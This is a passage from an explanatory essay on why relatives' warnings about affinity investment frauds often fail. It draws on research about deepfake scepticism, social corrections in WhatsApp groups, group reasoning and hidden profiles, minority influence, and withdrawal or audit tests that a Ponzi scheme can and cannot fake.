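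If a relative correctly judges 57 percent of both real and fake videos, their claim that a video is fake has a likelihood ratio of 57/43, or about 1.3. A listener who had put the chance of a fake at 10 percent should raise it to about 13 percent. Dismissing "it looks fake to me" is therefore only a small mistake, but a relative who has found out that the bank account belongs to a stranger deserves far more attention.

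By the same figures, if the relative comments on 1,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, the relative will call 57 of the fakes and 387 of the real videos fake, so 387 of 444 accusations will be wrong. Even a few mistakes, such as calling a friend's holiday clip or a genuine message from the bank fake, may be enough for the family to reasonably conclude that the relative calls everything AI. They will then give the next accusation even less weight.

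General warnings about deepfakes can create the same problem. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow told people that deepfakes existed and then showed them political videos. The warning made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, and did not help them spot manipulated ones.

Showing that something is AI-made may also not convince people that it is dishonest. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered people's belief in them, but only about a third as much as labeling them false. Companies use artificial presenters in honest training videos, and honest people use AI to write their messages. Members of a group that already credits its profits to AI may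 see nothing odd in a professor who is an avatar.

Fraudsters can also exploit doubt about real evidence. As the public learns that recordings can be faked, dishonest people can more easily dismiss genuine ones. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). In a family or a chat group, a promoter could say that AI made a warner's screenshot or a central bank's video.

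Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea on politicians in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence of the scandal was a written report, but not when it was a video. Much of a warner's evidence is text, such as a regulator's notice or a copied chat, so denials may work against it too. However, applying a finding about voters to investors is an inference, and people may have grown more suspicious of video since the experiments.

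A deepfake may influence viewers even when they accept that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. They first warned some participants that the video was fake. Many of these participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

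In this experiment, the warning came before the video, from an experimenter whom participants had no reason to distrust. A relative usually gives a warning after the target has been exchanging messages with the scammer for weeks, so the experiment may understate how hard it is to get someone to heed one. But the participants had nothing to lose by judging a stranger carelessly, and someone about to send money might think harder.

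Similar effects occur without AI. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Video might leave a stronger impression than a written report, but testing this would require an experiment with the same content and correction in both formats.

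## What happens when members correct each other

When a nephew replies in the family chat that a message his aunt forwarded is false, the whole family can read his reply. Researchers call this a social correction, and they have studied it mostly with political and medical rumours, which usually cost the believer much less money than a fraudulent investment does. But a public correction can embarrass the aunt whether the message was about a miracle cure or a trading robot.

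### How often anybody objects

Garimella (2023), in *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp*, looked for corrections in two sets of Indian political chats. One set came from 725 public groups during the 2019 national election, and most members of these groups were strangers. The other came from 417 private groups in the state of Uttar Pradesh, made up mostly of party workers who knew one another. Garimella searched for the word "fake" and its equivalents in several Indian languages, and annotators who knew local politics checked whether each message corrected a false claim.

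Members of the private groups corrected only about 11 percent of the misinformation. The search found 84 corrections, made by 78 of more than 30,000 members. Most of the other false posts either suited the group's politics or were pushed out of view by newer messages. Garimella found only three cases in which a member corrected a false claim that favoured the group's own side, and almost all false claims in an investment group are of that kind.

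Almost half of the corrections in the private groups were polite, such as "This is fake brother", and few were insulting. Few included evidence, and fewer than six corrections across the public and private groups linked to a fact-checking website. Members were often curt or rude to outsiders and spammers but usually courteous to active members.

Correcting a rumour can also lead to sceptics leaving the group. In one chat, a member posted a false report that a former finance minister had died, and another member called it fake. A third member then left, complaining that too many people in the group posted fake news, and the member who had corrected the report said they were leaving too. Their departures would remove the people most likely to object to the next rumour.

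These figures leave out corrections sent privately to the poster, which people who know each other may well prefer. Also, 97 percent of the members were men, so the chats are a poor guide to how women correct one another.

### Why relatives soften what they say

Children in India learn to defer to their elders, so they do not question what a parent or uncle forwards, according to Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025). Some object, but carefully. For *Facing Falsehoods* (2022), Malhotra and Pearce interviewed 26 people in Delhi, aged 18 to 26, about correcting older relatives on WhatsApp.

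Many of them worried about *izzat*, an Indian idea of honour and reputation held by families as well as individuals. A young person who contradicts an elder in front of others can damage the elder's izzat and that of their own parents. Rahat, a student, feared that distant relatives would blame "my parents' upbringing". Udita asked a cousin to correct the cousin's own parents so that nobody would report Udita for disrespect.

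Members could be blunt with parents and other close relatives. They preferred to be indirect with others, for example by giving general advice about forwarded messages or raising the wider subject in casual conversation. Some sent a link to a credible source, which let them contradict an elder without writing "you're wrong".

Such tact may make a warning easier to miss. An uncle who agrees that people should check what they forward may not realise that his nephew is warning him about his own investment. The grandfather with the health lectures accepted that earlier lectures were frauds but still trusted the latest one. Malhotra and Pearce did not measure whether polite corrections worked, and they analysed only cases where someone had spoken up.

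One of their interviews describes something close to a fraud warning. Virat's mother had shared a false claim about a brand of hand sanitiser and COVID-19. He told her in person that it was probably a marketing ploy, but did not dwell on the word "scam" because he did not want to imply that she was stupid. He also showed her a World Health Organization report, and he says she accepted that the claim was false. However, she had only forwarded a message, and the interview does not mention her losing money.

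Relatives in Britain also hold back from correcting each other. *From avoider to challenger* (Scott, Cecchinato and Warner, 2026) used interviews with 10 UK residents and two surveys, of 100 and 61 people, and sorted the responses into five types.

| Type | Tie to the person spreading the claim | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face challenger | Close | Objects in person, but worries about the relationship |
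| On-the-fence receiver | Close | Thinks people are entitled to their opinions, and sometimes objects with a joke |
| Conflict-avoidant receiver | Varies | Thinks it impolite to object, and talks around the subject |
| Can't-be-bothered receiver | Distant | Says nothing to the person, but may alert others who seem at risk |
| Digital challenger | Mostly in touch online | Objects online, with links and help from other relatives |

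Face-to-face challengers were the largest group, followed by on-the-fence receivers. The types are rough because all 61 people in one survey had also taken part in the other, and the researchers did not record what the misinformation was about. Face-to-face challengers often vented their frustration to relatives who already agreed with them. A family can therefore have many frank conversations about an uncle's investment that he never hears.

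*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), a Harvard discussion paper, includes interviews with 60 people in Nigeria and India. Most were willing to check a doubtful message, but would correct only senders who were close friends. Some Nigerians said it was against their culture to correct older people or those of higher status. The researchers found only four people who routinely corrected others: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor.

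This kind of deference would help an affinity fraud. Recruiters often rank above their recruits, as many did in WinCapita, so a recruit who grows suspicious may have to correct someone they would normally defer to.

### What the corrected person does next

People seem more willing to accept a correction from someone they know. Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber studied Twitter exchanges in which one user answered another's claim by citing a fact-checking website. According to 1Cademy's *Political fact-checking on Twitter* (2021), a set of notes on the research, users accepted 135 of 229 corrections, or 59 percent. They accepted 73 percent of corrections when the two users followed each other, but 39 percent from strangers.

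Users were also more likely to reply to someone they had a mutual connection with (44 percent) than to a stranger (24 percent). If the acceptance rates count only people who replied, users openly accepted about 32 percent of corrections from mutual contacts (0.44 × 0.73) and 9 percent from strangers (0.24 × 0.39). Some people who didn't reply may have accepted the correction privately.

According to the notes, the advantage of a mutual tie is 22 percent in this study and 31 percent in a second one. Both figures are lower than the raw gap of 34 percentage points, perhaps because they account for other differences between the users. The advantage is consistent with the intergroup sensitivity effect, but people may also choose their moments more carefully with friends and correct them only when the evidence is good.

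Corrections were accepted most often, 79 percent of the time, when the person making them followed the poster but the poster did not follow back. So besides friends, people may also listen to someone who has taken an interest in what they write.

People who accept a correction may not behave better afterwards. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. In the 24 hours after being corrected, the users retweeted lower-quality, more partisan news, and their retweets contained more toxic language, according to MIT News. The result does not show that the users believed the false claim more firmly, and Nieman Lab's *Someone wrong on the internet?* (2021) notes that researchers have found little evidence of this effect.

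Mosleh and colleagues considered two ways a correction might do harm. It could make people defensive, or it could shift their attention from whether a story is accurate to how they look to others. Either could happen to an uncle whose niece contradicts him in front of the family, though knowing that she cares about him could soften the effect.

In the private WhatsApp groups, Garimella found no sign that being corrected changed people's behaviour for better or worse, and 62 percent of those corrected posted misinformation again. Members of the public groups posted as often in the week after a correction as they had before it. One corrected member demanded to know what the corrector hoped to achieve and insisted that he had seen the story on television.

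### The people who only read the exchange

A correction that doesn't persuade the poster may still influence the other people in the chat. The communication researchers Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga call this observational correction. For *See Something, Say Something* (2018), they showed participants a simulated Facebook feed with a false story about the Zika virus and accurate stories supplied by either an algorithm or other users. The accurate stories reduced false beliefs by about the same amount in people with and without a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

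Onlookers have less to lose by changing their minds than the person who posted the claim, because they have not publicly committed to it and nobody has embarrassed them. Most studies of social correction test onlookers, so they provide little evidence about how posters respond to being corrected.

The largest Indian experiment was of this kind. For *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!* (2023), Badrinathan and Chauchard recruited about 5,100 people online and showed them screenshots of invented WhatsApp conversations. In each one, someone passed on a rumour, such as that cow urine cures cancer, and someone else replied. In the control condition, the reply was only "thank you" (Chowdhury, 2020, *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*). Other participants saw a reply that expressed doubt without giving a reason, or one that cited a source such as a fact-checking website.

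Corrections substantially reduced belief in the rumours, including those tied to religious or political identity. Citing a source made only a small difference, and only in a minority of cases. A reply that just said "I don't think that's true, bro" worked about as well as one that cited a credible fact-check.

The result is encouraging for a cousin who suspects a scheme but has no proof. But if any expression of doubt lowers belief, it may also lower belief in true stories, as Badrinathan and Chauchard point out in ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*. A scheme's promoter could use the same words to cast doubt on a central bank's notice.

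*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects in an experiment that surveyed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Participants rated nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw four of the false posts with a short corrective comment, and others saw the same comment with a link to a fact-check.

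On a scale from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 3 ("very accurate"), corrections lowered the ratings of false posts by between 0.01 and 0.16 points. Only the 0.16-point reduction, for comments with links in India, was statistically significant. It is equivalent to about one participant in six lowering their rating by one point and nobody else changing theirs. Across the three countries, adding a link made no significant difference. British participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, so their ratings had little room to fall.

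The different control conditions may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Altay and colleagues compared a correction with no comment, whereas Badrinathan and Chauchard compared it with "thank you". A reader could take thanks as a sign that someone else in the chat believed the rumour, which would make the correction look more effective. Families often reply to forwarded messages with thanks, so the comparison is realistic. It also suggests that a promoter's post is more credible when a relative replies with encouragement than when the relative stays silent.

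Evidence is mixed on who should make the correction. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2018), Vraga and Bode found that one reply from an ordinary user did not reduce false beliefs, but a reply from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. Altay and colleagues cite a later experiment by the same pair in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

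A warner should also be careful about reposting the claim. In an experiment for *Correcting What's True* (2025), Vraga and Bode found that audiences assume people endorse the stories they share. Vraga and Bode advise against sharing misinformation to debunk it. A relative who forwards a promoter's video with a sarcastic remark could advertise the scheme.

Onlookers can also pass a correction on. In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) asked people in India, Pakistan and Nigeria to name a close contact or an acquaintance who either shared their politics or did not. Participants then saw a false story that suited their own politics and imagined receiving a correction from that person. The 2020 discussion paper reports that about 950 people in each country passed the attention checks.

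Participants were more willing to pass on a correction from someone close to them, and most willing if that person also shared their politics. Closeness made no difference if participants did not believe the correction. Voice messages changed beliefs more than text or images did in India and Pakistan, the two countries where the researchers compared formats. Participants only imagined the sender, so the experiment could not capture the awkwardness of a real exchange. It still suggests that warnings can spread through the same relationships as fraud.

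### Notes written by a crowd

Some platforms have tried systems that don't rely on relatives to correct each other. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers in the Community Notes program write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note publicly if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

Anonymity spares people the social consequences of correcting someone, such as having their parents blamed. Scott and colleagues suggest that platform warnings could suit people who avoid conflict, because they would not have to confront anyone. But an anonymous note lacks the advantage that Margolin and his colleagues found for mutual contacts, so it may help onlookers more than the person who posted the claim.

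Notes normally cite sources, but Altay and colleagues' experiment suggests that a link alone adds little. They expect prominence to matter more, because a platform can place a note where every reader of the post sees it, while a comment may be lost among hundreds. They cite research showing that crowd-written corrections can reduce the spread of misinformation if the crowd is politically balanced.

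A study by Thomas Renault and colleagues found that a Community Note cut a post's later retweets by almost half. But many notes appeared after most of the sharing had already happened, so they made little difference to the post's total spread. Garimella observed a similar problem in WhatsApp groups, where if nobody corrected a false message immediately, usually nobody corrected it at all.

When a warning about a fraud is delayed, more people deposit money before they hear it. Take the earlier example of a Ponzi scheme that gained 4 members in its first month, 8 in its second and 16 in its third. If a cousin's warning at the end of the first month turns away half of the people who would have joined later, it spares 12 people. An official notice that turns away everyone spares 16 people if it appears one month after the cousin's warning, but nobody if it appears two months after.

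Crowd-written notes would miss much of an affinity fraud anyway. WhatsApp encrypts its chats, so the company cannot see false messages to attach notes to them. Promoters of BG Wealth did advertise publicly on Facebook, where notes are possible in principle, but adding one to a livestream in Tongan would take enough volunteers who understood Tongan. Investors could also vote against a note about their own scheme, and a system that looks for agreement between political opponents would not necessarily detect that all the objections came from people with money at stake.

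### From rumours to savings

None of these experiments tested a warning about an investment. The false posts that members corrected in Garimella's public groups included scams, but Garimella does not report responses to those corrections separately.

The findings about onlookers probably apply best to relatives who have heard about a scheme but have not paid. Like the study participants, they have no deposit to defend, and a single doubtful reply may be the only objection they see. If a family chat has one promoter, three investors and eight undecided relatives, someone whose warning fails to persuade the first four may still protect some of the other eight. But in the scheme's own chat group, most onlookers have already invested or work for the organisers, and some may be fake accounts.

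Investors in BG Wealth should be harder to persuade than the participants, because accepting a warning means giving up the balance on their screens. A person who stops believing that cow urine cures cancer has no such loss to accept. Investors also keep receiving what looks like evidence that the scheme works. Altay and colleagues measured beliefs in the same survey that showed participants the correction, whereas an investor might receive a payout the day after reading a warning. The promoter, who has commissions to protect, is also likely to respond to the warning.

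Researchers could test this without much difficulty using the Ontario Securities Commission's simulated social media site. They could add a relative's doubts beneath some of the fraudulent offers, have a promoter reply to half of those doubts, and compare how much money participants put into the frauds in each version.

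## When one correct member persuades the group

In some experiments, one person with the right answer persuades a whole group that had agreed on a wrong one, provided the others can see for themselves why it is right. Psychologists use the term "demonstrability" for the degree to which a correct answer can be shown to be correct. A relative who objects in a family chat usually sends a link or a short reply and rarely proves anything.

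### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale. At one end are problems such as algebra, where anyone who knows the rules can check a proposed answer. At the other are matters of judgement, such as choosing the best painting in a show. In Laughlin's experiments, one member who had solved a mathematical problem could often persuade the group, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On matters of judgement, groups tended to adopt the majority's view.

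On many problems, according to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, groups usually accept a correct answer if at least two members have reached it. One member is enough on insight problems, where the answer seems obvious once somebody explains it.

These rules lead to very different results. Suppose each member of a five-person family has a 20 percent chance of working out independently that an investment is a fraud. At least one will do so 67 percent of the time, at least two 26 percent of the time, and a majority only 6 percent of the time. A family that can recognise proof of fraud will therefore reject most frauds, while one that treats the question as a matter of opinion and votes will accept nearly all of them.

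In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis listed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The members agree on a system for solving the problem, such as the rules of algebra.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
4. The member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

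Motivation can be lacking even when the other conditions are met. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) re-examined demonstrability in work teams. Co-author Nathan Meikle says in the University of Kansas article *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that he might care more about pleasing his boss than about getting the right answer. A churchgoer whose minister is selling an investment has a similar conflict.

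### Argument against confidence

Groups also listen to confident people, so a correct member might persuade the group just by sounding sure. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tries to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence. In one of its puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

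The answer is yes whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

In an online experiment, participants solved the puzzle and then read a short argument against their answer, written by another participant. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 percent) switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had answered correctly switched. Among those who had been wrong, the more confident half changed their minds at least as often as the less confident half.

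Trouche and colleagues then had Swiss students attempt the puzzle alone and again in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 groups adopted the correct answer. In five of those groups, all the other members had agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, someone else was more confident than the member who was right. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had rejected the correct answer because its members reasonably argued that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

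Correct members persuaded their groups less often on another puzzle, given to French ten-year-olds. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector has made €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for looks like a loss. Groups with a correct member got this right in only 8 of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 on the two other problems, and confident members who were wrong often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the correct children could add up the transactions but could not explain what was wrong with the other way of counting.

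Someone warning about a Ponzi scheme has the same difficulty. A daughter can show with a calculator that no firm could earn 60 percent a month for long, but her father has been paid $200 and will ask where the money came from. To complete her argument, she has to explain how a fraud can pay him, which takes some knowledge of how Ponzi schemes work.

### Groups that talk online

Groups also do worse when some members never speak. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about the letters and numbers on them. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment in which 70 to 80 percent of people solved it after discussing it in small groups, compared with the usual 10 to 20 percent of people working alone.

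Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 groups that had discussed the same task by typing messages. By Shao's strictest count, 11 groups ended in full agreement on the right cards and 13 on wrong ones. The rest did not fully agree, partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted, and this count treats a silent member who had chosen different cards as disagreeing. Even so, members' average accuracy rose after discussion in 41 groups and fell in 4.

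A family chat probably has more in common with these groups than with students around a table. Shao also had groups of language models start from the human participants' initial answers. In groups where every human had spoken, the humans reached full agreement 51 percent of the time, and the models did so at least 85 percent of the time. When Shao disguised the puzzle, one set of model groups agreed on a wrong answer 74 percent of the time. This is another reason to be cautious about using simulated groups to predict how families and churches behave.

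Group members also need to be able to argue. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show one another their answers. Members of an investment group who post screenshots of their withdrawals are showing answers, and a leader who bans "negativity", as the leader of Jen McAdam's group did, prevents the discussion that might correct them.

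Discussion works best when people disagree but want the same outcome, according to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Two siblings deciding whether to invest their mother's savings fit that description, but a brother who earns commission on his sister's deposit does not, because he gains from it even if she loses money.

People tend to underestimate how much discussion helps. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*) asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups do on the Wason task, and even specialists underestimated how much better groups do. Someone with a good argument may therefore give up on it too soon.

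### When each member knows only part of the answer

Sometimes nobody in the group has the right answer yet, but the members could work it out by combining what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Suppose a mother, son and daughter are considering a scheme and begin by thinking it equally likely to be sound or a fraud. All three know that an uncle has received his payouts and that their minister speaks well of the promoter. They take these facts to favour the scheme by 6 to 1. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't:

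- the mother knows that the company's address is a rented mailbox
- the son knows that a friend waited a month for a withdrawal
- the daughter knows that the promoter sold an earlier scheme that collapsed

Suppose these facts are independent and each favours fraud by 3 to 1. Each person then has odds of fraud of 3 to 6, a probability of 33 percent. If they vote before they talk, all three will say that the scheme is probably sound. If they share everything, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 6, a probability of 82 percent. If only two mention what they know, the probability is 60 percent.

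In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when some of it was divided among the members, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recount in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Any of several members can raise a fact they all know, but a fact known to one person goes unmentioned unless that person raises it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and some groups simply bargain over the members' first preferences.

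In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of their privately held information did better. Whether members met in person or communicated by computer made no reliable difference.

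Experiments comparing individuals with real groups suggest that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared everything they knew, because people judge new information by whether it fits the choice they have already made. The father who likes the scheme, for example, may hear about the rented mailbox and decide that many modern companies have one.

### A dissenter who is wrong can still help

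Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three students the task of choosing an airline pilot from four candidates, C being the best.

| Candidate | What each member read | All the information together |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Each member therefore had reason to prefer A, B or D. The researchers asked everyone which option they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

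| Group | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the information, while groups whose members agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. One group that agreed did not discuss the candidates at all. Disagreement made members explain themselves, and some of the facts they brought up favoured a candidate that none of them had wanted.

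So an aunt who opposes a scheme because she would rather buy land could help expose it. Even if nobody cares about the land, her objection may prompt the son to mention his friend's delayed withdrawal. Asch's subjects also erred less when a dissenter gave a different wrong answer, but they gained only the courage to say what they could already see, whereas the family would learn something new.

The result may not carry over fully, because the researchers had told the students that one candidate was clearly best, and all the members wanted to find out which. Believing that there is a right answer itself helps a group find it. In Stasser and Dennis Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups given a murder mystery identified the culprit more often when they believed they had enough evidence to do so than when they believed they had to make a judgement. Relatives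 who say that "every investment is a gamble" treat a question of fact as a matter of judgement.

Disagreement does not always help. In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, groups split between two wrong options did no better than groups that agreed. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. A family may find that conflict harder to bear than colleagues would.

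Pooling information also works only if the members know different things. Twenty relatives who have all looked at the same app and heard the same promoter have little to pool, however long they talk.

### Minorities who keep disagreeing

The students in these experiments could give reasons, but Serge Moscovici, a French social psychologist, asked what a minority can achieve by consistency alone. In 1969 he and two colleagues showed groups of six women 36 blue slides and asked them to name the colours aloud. Two women in each group were actors who called every slide green.

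The real participants answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time, and 32 percent of them did so at least once. In groups without actors, only 0.25 percent of answers were "green". When the actors said "green" for only 24 of the 36 slides, the real participants did so 1.25 percent of the time, so the minority's influence depended on its consistency. In a later private test with colours between blue and green, participants who had heard the consistent minority were more likely to call the colours green, including some who had never said "green" aloud.

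Moscovici's two actors had far less influence than Asch's majorities, which led subjects to give the wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, though the tasks were different. When Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage later tried a single dissenter, hardly anyone followed, which is one more reason for a lone relative to look for an ally.

In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. Minorities had the most influence on answers that people gave privately and on subjects only indirectly related to the minority's argument. They had less influence on what people said in public, apparently because people do not want to be seen siding with a deviant few. Minorities had more influence when they seemed consistent. Moscovici's theory also predicts that some of the change appears later, but fewer experiments have followed participants long enough to test this.

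An uncle might therefore reject a warning in front of the family and stop adding money a month later. His niece, or a researcher who read only the chat, would probably count the warning as a failure. The delay matters more in a fraud than in a laboratory, because a warning he accepts only after his last deposit saves him no money.

Consistency means something different in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where a second warning adds no evidence if the person would have repeated it anyway. Moscovici argued that people notice a minority's persistence because the minority sacrifices something by persisting. Both can be right if the family knows that the niece could easily have dropped the subject and that she has lost friends over it.

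### The committed quarter

A large enough minority can change a whole group's habits. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large it must be in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Participants repeatedly met in pairs and chose a name for a face in a photograph, earning money if their choices matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added actors who always used a different name. When the actors made up less than a quarter of the group, an average of about 6 percent of the other members adopted the new name. At a quarter or more, between 72 and 100 percent did.

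The result may not apply to a family deciding whether an investment is a fraud. If it did, three determined sceptics could persuade the rest of a family of twelve. But the experiment concerned the name of a face, which is settled by agreement, while whether an investment is a fraud does not depend on how many relatives believe in it. Participants also earned money by matching their partners, so they had good reason to switch once they met the new name often enough. An investor who expects large profits does not gain by matching a sceptic.

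The mechanism doesn't favour true claims over false ones. A committed quarter of a chat group could be promoters, which in a group of 20 would take only five fake members.

The finding may apply better to a group's manners. Whether it is rude to ask a fellow churchgoer for audited accounts is a convention, and if a quarter of a congregation always asked, the others might come to expect the question. This is an inference, because Centola and colleagues studied how groups agreed on names for faces, not how religious communities behave.

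### Why fraud is hard to demonstrate

Whether a company has a licence or can return its investors' money is a question of fact. A warning about fraud should therefore be more like an algebra problem than a matter of taste, and one correct member should often be enough to persuade the group. But each of Laughlin's conditions can fail.

A correct member can fail to persuade the group when members do not agree on what would settle the question. A regulator's register will not convince an investor who believes that regulators attack every cryptocurrency. Members also need enough information to check the claim, which they lack when a promoter attributes the profits to a secret algorithm. They must know enough to follow the explanation, too. Harry Markopolos explained Madoff's impossible trades to SEC examiners who knew too little about options to understand him. Finally, the one person who understands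 the fraud may be afraid to speak or have only a few minutes at a family lunch to explain it.

Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, note that the most influential member in free discussion is not always the most accurate, because influence also depends on status and confidence. A family that cannot check the answer must rely on the standing of the people who disagree, and the recruiter often has higher standing.

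Fraudsters can also fake the results of tests meant to expose them. The best-known test of an investment is to withdraw some money. Suppose a young Ponzi scheme honours 95 of every 100 small withdrawals, while a sound firm honours 99 and fails on one for ordinary reasons. A successful withdrawal then has a likelihood ratio of 95/99, or 0.96, so it offers almost no reassurance, lowering a 10 percent suspicion of fraud only to 9.6 percent. A failed withdrawal is a serious warning, with a ratio of 5 that raises the suspicion to 36 percent.

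Passing a withdrawal test costs the operators very little. If a member deposits $500 and withdraws $100, the operators still have $400. The member has seen a withdrawal succeed and may now deposit $5,000.

Looking up a company fails in a similar way if the fraudster wrote the entry, as BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange did by filing forms with the SEC.

### Tests that are hard to fake

A sound firm would usually pass a good test, while a fraud would usually fail it or could pass only at great expense. In practice, this means relying on money or records that the promoter does not control.

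| Test | How a fraud can pass it | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a small sum | Return part of the member's own deposit | Withdraw the whole balance, with any fee deducted from it |
| Find the company on a regulator's website | File a form that nobody checks, or copy a real firm's name | Ask the regulator whether the firm has a licence to take the public's money, and call a licensed firm on the number the regulator holds |
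| Read the audit | Pay somebody to write one | Find the auditor in a public register of accountants and contact them independently |
| Watch the trading signals win on the platform | Invent the results | Have the promoter announce predictions in advance and compare them with public prices |

The fee in the first row may be the simplest demonstration. BG Wealth's operators demanded 12 percent of each member's balance before releasing the rest. A member whose app showed $50,000 could have asked them to keep $6,000 and send $44,000. An honest firm would have lost nothing by agreeing, but the operators could not take real money out of a balance that did not exist. Anyone in the family can follow this argument without knowing about cryptocurrency or trusting a regulator.

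Even a full withdrawal can succeed while a scheme is young. In the earlier example, 28 members had paid in $1,000 each and the promoter had $19,200 left, enough to repay 19 of them in full. A family of five that withdrew everything at once would get it all back and might wrongly conclude that the scheme was sound. The withdrawal would still save their money, as long as they did not put it back.

The last test compares BG Wealth's claim that its signals were 99.6 percent accurate with guessing. If the claim were true, ten predictions of whether Bitcoin would rise or fall would all be right 96 percent of the time. Someone guessing would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. Ten correct predictions would therefore favour the claim over guessing by nearly 1,000 to 1. One mistake among the ten would cut that to about 4 to 1, and two would favour guessing by about 60 to 1.

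A fraudster could still cheat by sending different predictions to different people. With 1,024 families, the fraudster could tell half that the price will rise and half that it will fall, drop the half that received the wrong prediction, and repeat. After ten rounds, one family would have seen ten correct predictions in a row. To prevent this, the promoter would have to make every prediction in public, where all the families could see the failures.

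Sound investments can fail some of these tests too. An honest fund may lock up its investors' money for a year, and an honest trader may refuse to disclose trades that competitors could copy. Neither practice proves fraud, so the family still has to judge how much to believe the promised returns, the promoter and the relative who warned them.

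## Measures that give a warning a better chance

Asking a promoter to take his fee out of a member's balance can expose a scam, because his refusal gives him away. Many families have nobody who will ask, so researchers, banks and governments have tried other measures, from training people before a promoter approaches them to holding back their money when persuasion fails.

### Training before the first offer

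In psychology, inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative message, with a warning and a rebuttal, so that they resist the real thing later. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game based on this idea with 3,000 people in India. Players meet simulated scams, choose how to respond, and then learn which tactic the scammer used, such as fake testimonials or a small request that grows.

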